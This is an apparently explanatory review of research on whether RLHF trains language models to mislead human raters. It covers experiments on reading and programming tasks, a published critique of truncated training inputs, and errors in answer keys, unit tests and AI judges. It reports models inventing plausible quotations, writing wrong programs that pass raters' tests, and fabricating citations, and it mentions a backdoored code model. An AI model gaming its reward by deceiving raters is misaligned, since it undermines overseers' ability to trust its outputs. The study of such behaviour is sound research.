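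There is no equivalent benchmark for programs. The "before" model got only about 35% of them right, so a rater with no other information should reject every program, and would then approve no wrong ones. After RLHF, raters approved 47.9% of wrong programs, but this doesn't show that they would have done better by guessing at random.

### Checks on the result

A few unusually gullible raters could have produced these averages. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each rater's error rate on the two versions of the model. The rate was higher after RLHF for 71% of raters with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. They also tested whether the average increase per rater could plausibly be zero. The p-values, which give the chance of seeing an increase at least this large if the true average increase were zero, were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049.

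The programming figure only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold, which isn't surprising with ten raters. All three tests concern the evaluation error rate, which includes mistaken rejections, rather than the false approval rate in the headline. With about 100 questions and one verdict on each, chance would typically move the difference between two false approval rates by about 7 points. Rises of 18 to 24 points are well beyond that, though the calculation is rough because it treats every verdict as independent.

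The table also shows signs of noise. The two reading setups started from the same model, yet its false approval rate before RLHF was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The setups used different questions, because each set depended on what the trained model got wrong, and the verdicts differed too. The rate varied by nearly 6 points for the same model, so we probably shouldn't draw conclusions from the gap between the 24.1-point and 23.5-point rises.

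In programming, there is reasonable evidence that raters did not try less hard on the trained model's outputs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 on each of the original model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs. The evidence from the reading task is weaker because raters used the full three minutes for both versions. If the trained model's arguments needed more time to check, the limit would have prevented raters from taking it.

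Wen and colleagues also looked at how confident raters were when they were wrong. On reading questions, RLHF led raters to approve more wrong answers with 100% confidence. On programs, the increase was mainly in approvals with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare a program free of bugs. Raters were cautious even though, under the pay scheme, they gave up money by not claiming to be certain.

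### Training on true correctness instead

Reinforcement learning itself might make outputs more convincing, whatever it rewards. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained the models again, this time rewarding actual correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing all the APPS tests. Raters then judged the outputs on a random 160 of the 250 questions.

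This time correctness improved, which also indicates that the training code could teach the models something useful. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the training reward cause models to exploit raters' weaknesses.

The programming half of this control is more convincing than the reading half because its two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. Under the stricter reward, raters were more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On the reading task, the new reward didn't depend on the argument at all, so the model had no incentive to write a better one. Raters found its explanations unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which counted as rejection. The reading control therefore shows that raters are harder to mislead when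 training doesn't reward persuasive writing, but it didn't test rewarding good arguments together with correct answers, which is what developers would normally want.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before RLHF, the model already invented evidence for its reading answers, but the quotations it made up were often irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, its inventions were more plausible, like the statistics about open-access journals described earlier. It also became better at selecting real text that seemed to support its answer. One question was whether the Belphins, who rule Earth in a story, were robots or an alien race. Both versions of the model wrongly chose the alien race. The original model quoted a line in which a character insists on being happy, and a rater objected that this didn't support the answer. The model trained with RLHF quoted lines that mentioned the stars, and a rater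 accepted them as the evidence needed.

The arguments also became more consistent. In another case, the original model gave long arguments for one option and then for the other, so the rater was unsure which was its answer. The trained model's arguments all supported the same wrong option.

Some logical errors became harder to spot after training. One question asked how "hybrid" open-access journals differ from full ones, and both the original and the trained model chose the wrong answer, that hybrid journals use "green" open access and full journals use "gold". The original model's argument described hybrid journals as mixing the two, and a rater noticed that this contradicted the answer. The trained model's argument gave the same reason for both labels, that authors can pay to make an article open. That fact can't support both labels, but a rater thought the argument had "reasonable logic".

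In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one problem, a set of winter tyres wears out after a certain number of days. The trained model's program divided the number of freezing days by the number of days a set lasts and rounded up, regardless of when in the winter the freezing days fell. It passed three of the rater's tests, including one that the original model's program had failed, but only 44.7% of the APPS tests.

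The model never saw the raters' tests during training. Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict them, but there could be a simpler explanation. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and raters also wrote easy tests, so a program that handled simple inputs would pass both sets.

The programs also became harder to read. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the separate paths through a program. In one problem about rearranging a list, the original program put its main check in a helper function, and the rater easily saw the mistake. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions instead, so the rater resorted to writing tests and wrongly judged the program correct when it passed them all. It passed only 26.8% of the APPS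 tests, while the original passed 58.3%.

Raters also used shortcuts that stopped working after the training. For example, they often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs. In a problem about giving change to customers in a cinema queue, the original program looked up the customer two places back without checking that there was one, and the rater noticed the missing check. The trained model's program included the check and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong.

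Apart from the two measures of readability, this evidence consists of selected cases, with no count of how often each kind of change occurred. The cases also differ in whether the program got worse. The program for the tyre problem passed more of the APPS tests than the original (44.7% against 34.2%), so it was arguably a better program with a less obvious bug. The program for the list problem was both worse and harder to check.

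### Detecting the wrong programs from inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal wrong programs that raters can't recognise. Researchers at Anthropic had used a probe, a simple detector that reads this activity, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe distinguished flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues trained a more elaborate version of the probe and tried many settings, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

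The probe may have worked on the deliberately sabotaged model because that model had to treat triggered prompts differently from others, giving the probe a difference to detect. A model that exploits raters need not represent its wrong programs differently from its correct ones. But the probe may also have been too crude to detect a difference that did exist in the model trained on human approval. Either way, its success on models built to mislead did not predict how well it would work on that model.

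### The limits that the researchers state

Wen and colleagues list three main limits. They tested only two kinds of task, although they expect the effect to extend to others, such as open-ended questions and practical software engineering, because the training rewards for those tasks have similar weaknesses. They did not vary the skill of their raters, and more or less capable people might give different results under the same time limits. They also asked raters to judge only whether an output was correct. Raters who had to give more detailed feedback, such as marking which step was wrong, might be harder to mislead.

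Their list doesn't include the training inputs. Chandna and colleagues found that these were so heavily truncated that the reading model usually couldn't have worked out the right answer. When they reran one setup with full passages and a newer model, the reward hacking disappeared.

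## The dispute over what caused the rise

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found the truncation while trying to repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment with AI feedback in place of human feedback. They started by running the original code for the reading task, and their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The original "before" model also favored one letter, choosing B 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues hadn't known. Chandna and colleagues found this suspicious and went through the code line by line. They posted their findings in December 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and then published them in the blog track of ICLR 2026.

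### What the model and the reward model could see

The training code kept only 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. The dataset's paper, *QuALITY* (2021), reports that passages average 5,159 tokens, and Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096, so some shortening was unavoidable.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage, along with the question and its two options, and asked whether the shortened version contained enough to settle the answer. GPT-4o judged the shortened version insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of a separate validation set. The estimate relies on an AI model's judgment, but GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so it probably understood most of them.

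The reward models had even less information, because they scored each answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the passage. The general reward model scored answers this way even though it had been trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where a prompt normally includes whatever text the user wants to discuss.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off each problem description after 384 tokens, so the model never saw the end of about a third of them. (Chandna and colleagues give 35% in their summary and roughly 30% in their detailed analysis.) The model's programs also had to fit into 384 tokens.

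### Why these conditions favor persuasive answers

Think of what the reading model could do to raise its score. It could choose the right option more often, but for nearly nine questions in ten it didn't have the information to do so. If it answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed on the others, its accuracy would be

$$0.136 + 0.864 \times 0.5 \approx 0.57$$

It was already right about 52% of the time before RLHF, so perfect reading could have added about 5 points.

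Even those 5 points would have added little to the model's reward, because the reward model couldn't check the choice against the passage. Suppose the model writes two answers to the same question. The first picks the right option and supports it with a vague summary. The second picks the wrong option and supports it with an invented quotation that fits perfectly. Anyone with the passage could see that the quotation isn't in it. Without the passage, the second answer looks better supported, so it gets the higher score, and the algorithm makes answers like it more common.

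Over thousands of questions, the score depends heavily on the model's argument and little on which option it picks. The model can therefore pick the same letter every time and improve only its arguments for it.

The reward model did have some clues to the right answers, though. *QuALITY* includes a test in which AI models saw the questions and all four options but no passage. The best model chose correctly 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So models can infer some answers from the wording alone, and a reward model could learn to favor those. Arguments for right answers may also be more coherent on average. But these are weak clues, and training can teach a model to write coherent arguments for wrong answers too.

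*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the study that supplied the human verdicts for the task-specific reward, provides separate evidence that this can happen to judges who lack the source text. In one format it tested, a single AI adviser argued for an answer to a judge who couldn't read the story. The researchers made the adviser more persuasive by having it write several arguments and keeping the one preferred by a model that also couldn't read the story. This made judges less accurate, because the selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. When two AI advisers argued for opposite answers, the same kind of selection made judges more accurate.

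Wen and colleagues' setup is closer to the single-adviser case, since nobody argues against the model. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers in the debate study assigned each adviser an answer to defend. Still, the comparison makes the proposed mechanism more believable and suggests that the rise in false approvals depended on the conditions under which the model was trained and judged.

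### The reruns

Chandna and colleagues tested their explanation on one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward. They first ran roughly the original code and reproduced the original pattern of the training score rising while accuracy falls slightly, which they call reward hacking.

They then made three changes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama 3.1-8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, whereas the original model had answered first and then justified its answer. With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the training score also rose.

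In a third run, they kept the new model and prompts but brought back the cuts, so the model again received a drastically shortened passage and the reward model received none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return.

| Run | Model | Passages | Prompts | Accuracy after training | Original pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Llama 2 | Cut | Original | Slightly lower than before | Yes |
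| All changes | Llama 3.1 | Full | New | 72% | No |
| Cuts restored | Llama 3.1 | Cut | New | Near chance | No |

The second and third runs differ only in the passages, so their comparison gives good evidence that the missing text prevented the model from learning to be right. (Not all of the gain need be better reading. The training curve starts at 36%, which is worse than guessing, and some early answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion.)

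The first and third runs both used cut passages, but only the first showed reward hacking. So the missing text was not enough to produce it once the model and prompts had changed. This contradicts Chandna and colleagues' claim in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference, but the team did not test the two separately.

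The prompts are a plausible explanation. They describe a checker that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Fabricated evidence was one of the main ways the original model misled people. If the reward model gives invented quotations lower rewards, training encourages them less, even when the reward model has no access to the story.

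Chandna and colleagues argue that the original result looks fragile whichever change made the effect disappear. If it was the newer model, the effect may not carry over to other models. If it was the prompts, a fairly small step towards realism was enough to remove the effect. This is a fair argument about how widely the result applies, but it doesn't establish which change was responsible. Finding out would take more runs, such as the new model with the old prompts. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the researchers had a limited academic budget.

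### What the reruns could not test

No people rated any of the new outputs, so the reruns did not directly measure the false approval rate. Chandna and colleagues relied on the training score and accuracy instead. They justify this with Wen and colleagues' theory that a model learns to exploit the reward model first and people second. They reason that if the first step doesn't happen, the second shouldn't either.

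But raters can become worse at catching wrong answers even as a model becomes more accurate. A reward model given the full passage may score answers higher for being correct and higher still for sounding correct, in which case training would increase both. The improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were.

Before training, 51% of answers were wrong. If the false approval rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would have fallen from about 24% to about 20%. Users would have seen slightly fewer misleading answers overall, even though raters would have become much worse at rejecting the wrong answers that remained.

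Definitions of reward hacking also differ. Chandna and colleagues count it only if the training score rises and accuracy falls, while Wen and colleagues require only that the score improve greatly and correctness not improve. A run in which the score rose greatly while accuracy stayed near chance would therefore be reward hacking under the second definition but not the first. In the original experiment with the general reward, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so the difference between a slight fall and no change shouldn't matter much. The absence of a rising score with falling accuracy in the third run is therefore less reassuring than the gain in accuracy in the second.

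Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the reading setup with the task-specific reward either. They see no reason it wouldn't have the same problem, since that reward model was neither trained on the passages nor given them later. This is probably right, but it is an inference from the code.

For programming, they checked the accuracy of the original "before" model, which was 35% as expected, and measured how much text the limits removed. They suggest that the limit on output may have pushed the model towards dense programs, because a program that ran past the limit would lose its ending and probably fail. This might explain why the trained model used fewer helper functions. The limit could also have raised false approvals. If some of the original model's programs were cut off, raters would have rejected them at once, and training that taught the model to finish in time would have removed this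 obvious sign of failure.

However, in the LessWrong version they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect on programming. The model could read about two thirds of the problems in full, and its reward depended on running the program, so it had a chance to improve.

### The reply from the original researchers

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues defend the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers deliberately make flawed so that they can study the consequences. They intended the rewards to be flawed, but they did not prompt the model to deceive people, train it on examples of deception or reward it for deceiving anyone. The people who judged the answers also differed considerably from the reward model, so an answer that fooled one would not necessarily fool the other.

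The reward model had no passage, but the human raters did, and they had three minutes to search it. They still approved more of the wrong answers. The finding that the tricks also worked on people therefore holds, regardless of how the tricks arose.

On the cut passages, Wen and colleagues reply that popular reinforcement learning software, including the trlx library they used, often truncates inputs. They accept that leading companies can probably afford to train on long texts but say many smaller ones may not be able to. This shows that truncation happens, but not that developers commonly train a model on questions it mostly can't answer. A developer who measured accuracy would have seen it stuck near 50% and looked for a fault, while one who measured only approval would have thought the model had improved, which is the mistake Wen and colleagues warn about.

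They also say that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate real raters, who can't read a long reference text for every answer. Human feedback on long documents does have this weakness. But a rater who skims a passage can sometimes catch an invented quotation, which a reward model without the passage can never do. In the debate study that they cite as a precedent, judges without the text had help that the reward model lacked, including verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing debater. The argument also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question.

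The two sides disagree most about the word "unintended". Wen and colleagues now describe intention as a spectrum and acknowledge that people may draw the line in different places. Training a model on examples of lying is clearly at one end. A reward that predictably favors unsupported claims falls somewhere in the middle, even if nobody wanted the model to mislead people. But in the paper they had promised to study what "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", which puts their experiment at the other end. Describing the experiment as a model organism is easier to defend but supports a smaller claim.

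### Whether the paper disclosed the missing text

Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention these features of the setup anywhere. This is slightly too strong for the reward model. A table in the paper's appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument. The list accurately omits the passage.

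But this is only a weak hint about the reward model, and few readers would have understood it as a disclosure. The same table lists only the question and answer options as inputs for the model being trained, although that model also received part of the passage. A reader could easily have assumed that the table left out the passage for brevity in both cases. The main text describes passages of about 5,000 tokens, and the paper never mentions that the model being trained saw less than a tenth of that, which made most questions unanswerable.

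Most of the passage was missing, so the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. But when accuracy failed to rise, readers would naturally have concluded that RLHF had taught the model to persuade instead of teaching it to answer correctly.

### How training on true correctness could still help

One result seems to conflict with this account. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing the right option, its correctness improved, which they took as a sign that their training code worked. That run probably used the same cut passages, and if so, it is unclear why correctness improved.

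Part of the rise could have come from the questions that the shortened passages did answer. GPT-4o also applied a strict standard, since it had to say whether the text settled the answer unambiguously, and an opening paragraph might make one option more likely without doing that. Because the reward came from an answer key, the model could also learn which features of the questions and options tend to give away the right answer, without needing the passage. An AI model scored 43.3% on *QuALITY* without passages, which shows that such features exist. That figure doesn't translate directly to this experiment, where the model chose between the right option and the most tempting wrong one, but some advantage over guessing would probably remain.

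The improvement could also be due to chance. If Wen and colleagues measured it on the 160 questions that raters judged in this control, a change of a few points would be weak evidence of a real improvement, because the standard error of a single accuracy figure near 50% is about 4 points.

The control therefore confirms that the model could learn something from the code when the reward was accurate, but not that it had enough of the passage to do the task. The control also helps separate the two faults, because a reward based on an answer key doesn't depend on how convincing an argument is. False approvals rose much less with that reward, so cutting the passages was probably not enough to produce the large rise. The rise also needed a reward that favored convincing arguments whether or not they were true.

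### Measuring the rise and explaining it

Chandna and colleagues found faults in the training code that affected how the model learned to write its answers but did not affect the raters. The faults therefore don't invalidate the observation that raters approved substantially more wrong answers from the trained model, even though the raters had the whole passage.

It also remains likely that the training caused the rise, since the two versions of the model differed only in their training and Wen and colleagues compared false approvals on the same questions. By the definition used here, this is still rater exploitation. But the experiment can't establish which part of the training was responsible, because the trained version combined RLHF with cut passages and a reward model that couldn't check anything. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of RLHF without those other two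 conditions.

The claim that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing is therefore weaker than it first appeared, especially for the reading task. The programming result is better supported, although the model in that task was trained against a simulated rater.

Chandna and colleagues consider it clear that optimizing for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they question how much of it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgments in the usual way, and they think the published increases are probably much too large. Ordinary training must include some questions that a model can't answer and a rater can't check. In the original reading task, such questions made up most of the training data, so the size of the effect there is a poor guide to its size when they are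 a small minority.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human raters and full passages. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which used a different setup, compared a model before and after RLHF and found that more answers received the highest satisfaction rating after RLHF. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to give a false impression). These results support the broader concern that people can like a model's answers more while the answers become more misleading. But the study counted kinds of misleading language, so its figures can't replace a new measurement of how often raters approve wrong answers.

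## What counts as verified correctness

The two sides in the dispute over the reading experiment disagreed about how Wen and colleagues trained the model, but both accepted the answer key. Every false approval rate depends on something like that key, because an approval counts as false only if some other procedure has determined that the answer is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues call the ideal procedure an "oracle" and note that researchers generally have no direct access to one. In practice, researchers use a reference check that is easier to carry out but sometimes wrong.

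If a reference check marks a correct output as wrong, a rater who rightly approves that output will seem to have made a mistake. If the check passes a wrong output, nobody will notice when a rater mistakenly approves it too.

### Untimed readers and domain experts

The answer key for the reading questions in *QuALITY* came from a majority vote of readers. They read each passage in full and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. The researchers kept a question only if one answer won a majority and most readers considered the question clear and answerable. About 12% of the questions failed this test. Writing and checking cost $9.10 per question, including the discarded ones.

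The researchers then had three new readers answer 367 of the questions. The new readers' majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of them. It matched on 97.0% of easy questions and 89.1% of hard ones, meaning those that most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the passage. Some of the mismatches must be the new readers' mistakes, so the key is probably wrong less than 6.5% of the time, unless both groups tended to misread a question in the same way.

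Careful reading is enough to check an answer about a short story, but not one about quantum mechanics. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% of them right, after more than 30 minutes per question with full use of the web. Experts in the field got 65%, and guessing would yield 25%.

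NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, written by one of GPQA's creators, discusses that 65% agreement rate. When an expert disagreed with the question's writer, either of them could be at fault. In about a quarter of these cases, the expert looked at the intended answer and explained their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%, so up to 26% of the original questions may be flawed. The project cost about $120,000. Experts earned almost $100 an hour and spent roughly two hours in total on each question.

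Experts can also agree with a question's writer when the question is faulty. The NYU post describes a physics question that misused a technical term and had an error in a formula. The first expert to check it missed the intended answer, but blamed their own carelessness and said they liked the question.

### Answer keys

An answer key records judgments that people made earlier. Reusing it takes almost no effort, and a model's persuasive argument can't change it. But any mistakes in it remain until someone looks for them and corrects them.

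FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

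Even when the answer key is correct, the grader can make mistakes in comparing it with the model's answer. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, distinguishes ambiguous questions and wrong keys from grading faults, such as rejecting "4.00" because the key has "4". Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by AI models on six sets of physics problems. The question or the key was at fault in 194 cases, the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer in 95, and the mistake was the model's in the remaining 19. In one case, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, although it equals the key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

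For four of the six sets, Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions where the grader had rejected all of one model's attempts. Their figures therefore show how often a rejection was unjustified but give little information about how often the grader accepted a wrong answer.

An answer key also covers only the final answer. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions by leading models without seeing an automatic auditor's labels. They found invalid shortcuts in about 46% of the mathematics solutions and 33% of the chemistry solutions. An answer key is therefore the wrong reference if raters are supposed to judge the reasoning.

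### Unit tests

A failed unit test proves that a program is wrong if the test is sound, but passing proves much less, because no practical number of tests can cover every input.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced an AI system for programming contests, reports a check of the APPS tests. The researchers took 50 APPS problems that one of their models had apparently solved, examined one passing program for each by hand, and found that 60% of these programs were wrong. The model had made 10,000 attempts at each problem, so wrong programs had many chances to pass the tests. Wen and colleagues used one program per problem and had more tests on average (34 instead of 21), so their error rate was probably lower, but some of the programs they counted as correct were probably still wrong.

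More tests can largely solve this problem. The AlphaCode researchers added tests to their own dataset by altering existing inputs and keeping the new ones on which 30 correct programs gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12 to 204, and the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%.

Tests written for real software often make the opposite error and reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in an existing program. Three experts reviewed each task before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%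 of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of how the fix was written. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI audited only tasks that its model struggled with, so 59.4% is too high an estimate for the whole set, but the faulty tasks it found alone make up about 16% of the 500. The company recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests rejected correct work and others passed incomplete work, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

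### How reference errors change the false approval rate

Suppose a reference check marks 100 outputs as wrong, but 5 of them are right, and raters approve 40% of wrong outputs and 80% of right ones. They approve 38 of the 95 wrong outputs and 4 of the 5 right ones, so the observed false approval rate is 42%. If 20 of the 100 are right instead, raters approve 32 of the wrong outputs and 16 of the right ones, and the observed rate is 48%.

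In general, let $m$ be the share of outputs marked wrong that are in fact right. With $f$ for the true false approval rate and $h$ for the correct approval rate, as before,

$$f_{\text{observed}} = (1-m) \cdot f + m \cdot h = f + m(h-f)$$

This assumes that raters approve the mislabelled outputs as often as other correct ones. If $m$ rose from 5% to 20% between the two rounds of rating, the observed rate would rise by 6 points even if raters judged as well as before and the wrong outputs were no more convincing.

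A constant error does less harm than one that changes. The table shows the effect of a constant $m$ and a changing $m$, with $h$ fixed at 80%.

| | $m$ before and after | True rate before and after | Observed rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs become more convincing, constant error | 10%, 10% | 40%, 60% | 44%, 62% |
| Nothing changes except the reference error | 5%, 20% | 40%, 40% | 42%, 48% |
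| Wrong outputs become more convincing, reference error falls | 20%, 5% | 40%, 46% | 48%, 48% |

With a constant error, a true rise of 20 points shows up as 18. The estimate is a bit too small, but it has the right sign. When the error changes, it can produce a rise from nothing or cancel a real one. (A constant error can also mislead if raters become better at recognising correct outputs, because they will then approve more of the mislabelled ones. If $m$ is 20%, a 10-point increase in $h$ adds 2 points to the observed rate.)

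$m$ can change even if the reference check stays the same. Suppose a check rejects 10% of correct outputs and never passes a wrong one. If a model is right on 50 of 100 questions, the check marks 55 outputs as wrong, 5 of which are right, so $m$ is 9%. If training raises the model to 80 correct answers, the check marks 28 outputs as wrong, 8 of which are right, so $m$ is 29%. With the same raters as above, the observed false approval rate rises from about 44% to 51% because the model improved. As a model gets better, a larger share of its apparent errors are errors in the check, which may be why Ansari and colleagues found so few real mistakes among the rejected answers of a very strong model.

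The reading experiment avoids most of the problems caused by errors in the answer key. Wen and colleagues compared false approvals on questions where the model made the same wrong choice before and after training, so any key error was present in both rounds. Key errors could have produced the whole 24-point rise only if at least 24% of these questions had the wrong answer marked as right. At exactly 24%, raters would have had to approve none of the mislabelled answers before training and all of them afterwards. The model was close to guessing, so these questions were not especially likely to have a bad key. Judging by the 6.5% disagreement among untimed readers, key errors can't account for much of the rise.

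### Mistakes that raters and experts share

The formula accounts for correct outputs that the check marks as wrong, but wrong outputs that pass the check are harder to account for because the calculation excludes them.

Suppose a model writes 100 wrong programs. Ten have bugs subtle enough to get past the unit tests, and raters approve 80% of those. The other 90 have more obvious bugs and fail the tests, and raters approve 30% of them. The true false approval rate is 35%, but the researchers know about only the 90 that failed, so they report 30%. After training, 40 of the 100 programs have subtle bugs. If raters approve each kind at the same rate as before, the true rate is now 50%, but the researchers will still report 30%. They will also count 30 more programs as correct and conclude that the model has improved.

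This could have happened to some extent with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the APPS tests are weak. The true rise might then be larger than the 18 points they report. But measured correctness barely changed, so a big increase in undetected bugs would have required a similar fall in the number of programs that really worked.

The same thing can happen with expert judges. An essay with an invented but plausible statistic may convince both a hurried rater and a professor who doesn't look the statistic up. If training makes such essays more common, approval and "verified" correctness will rise together, and the approval gap will be near zero. Researchers therefore need a reason to think the experts would catch what the raters miss.

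Extra time gives such a reason when the raters' main difficulty was getting through the material. For half of the questions in *QuALITY*, most people given 45 seconds answered wrong, but readers with unlimited time got most of those questions right. On GPQA, skilled outsiders with half an hour and a web browser scored only 9 percentage points above guessing. They had plenty of time to look things up but lacked the knowledge to judge what they found.

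Adding more experts helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five experts is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they are all fooled by the same answers, the vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as one expert. *ChemExplain* (2026) reports that eight chemists answered 600 questions with an average accuracy of only 73.3%, but the answer in the key received the most votes on 99.7% of the questions. This suggests that their mistakes differed, because if another option had been especially tempting or equally valid, the chemists who missed the keyed answer would have tended to agree on it.

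An expert who grades a model's finished essay can also be swayed by it, so it is safer to have experts answer the question themselves before they read the model's attempt. The readers who set the *QuALITY* key voted before the language models in the later experiment existed, so those models' arguments could not have influenced them. A check can still overlap with the training in other ways. In the programming task, the reference check included the two easy tests used for the training reward, which could have made the trained model look slightly more correct than it was.

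### An AI judge in a study of fabricated citations

An AI judge with web search can check far more claims than experts could. It can report whether it found a source, but it can't establish that none exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, published November 2026) shows how much work it takes to find out whether such a judge can be trusted. Naboulsi asked whether the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot leads it to invent sources, and preregistered the hypotheses and main analyses before querying any model. No human raters judged the answers, so the study has no false approval rate, but it depends on the same kind of reference check.

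Twelve models, four from successive stages of training in each of three families, answered 900 questions about case law, medicine and other academic research. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and others had no correct citation because they were about things that did not exist. Each model answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations.

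A program first looked up every citation in databases of papers and court cases. The lookup was right on only 46% of a sample of 50 citations that Naboulsi had labelled by hand, mostly because it failed to find works that exist. An AI judge with web search then examined the 31,980 citations that the lookup had not confirmed, and accuracy on the sample rose to 96%.

Of the 50 citations, 44 were real, so a judge that called everything real would have scored 88%. With a sample this small, the difference between 88% and the system's 96% could easily be chance. Naboulsi therefore labelled another 150 citations, chosen to include more fabricated ones. Accuracy, weighted to represent the full set, was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". The system caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. One person made all the labels, so nobody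 knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

In the formula, $m$ was about 22% for this checker. If raters approved 40% of the answers with fabricated sources and 80% of the others, and the labels for answers were as unreliable as those for citations, a researcher would measure a false approval rate of about 49%.

The judge usually erred by calling a real work fabricated. It was right in 43 of 45 cases where it overruled the database and called a citation real, but in only 48 of 60 where it called one fabricated. The database lookup tended to accept fabricated works as real. Of 20 citations it had confirmed, only 12 were real. The judge had never looked at the citations the database confirmed, so Naboulsi had 6,852 of the riskiest ones rechecked. These riskier citations were most common in answers to the prompt that asked for citations, and correcting them substantially changed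 the study's main result, as described below.

The judge also changed partway through. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, then 49% of the next 7,500. Between those two periods, the share of citations it didn't check rose from less than 2% to 13%. Its checking then recovered, but it still labeled 50% of the remaining citations as fabricated. The mix of models, prompts and questions hardly differed between the three periods, so the change must have been in the judge, though Naboulsi could not establish why it happened.

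If the judge had checked all of the old model's answers before the new model's, the drift would have looked like a 12-point rise in fabrication caused by training. Because Naboulsi's periods contained almost the same mix of answers, the drift mainly made the overall rates less reliable. Naboulsi also tested whether the drift affected some groups more than others, and found no sign of this across stages of training ($p = 0.83$) and no clear sign across types of prompt ($p = 0.12$). Another test, based on how much checking the judge did, found a difference between prompts, but it came entirely from the prompt that encouraged models to admit uncertainty. Judging 500 citations a second time showed no detectable difference between prompts, but there were only about 62 citations per prompt in each period, too few to rule one out.

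The clearest result came from asking for sources in the prompt. This lowered the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 9% to under 1% in the three raw models, but raised it from 34% to 74% in the versions with further training, a difference of 48 points between the two changes. With the uncorrected database results, the difference would have been only 34 points, which shows how much an error that is more common under one prompt can distort a comparison. When the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources, 45% of the further-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation, so length explains only part of the rise.

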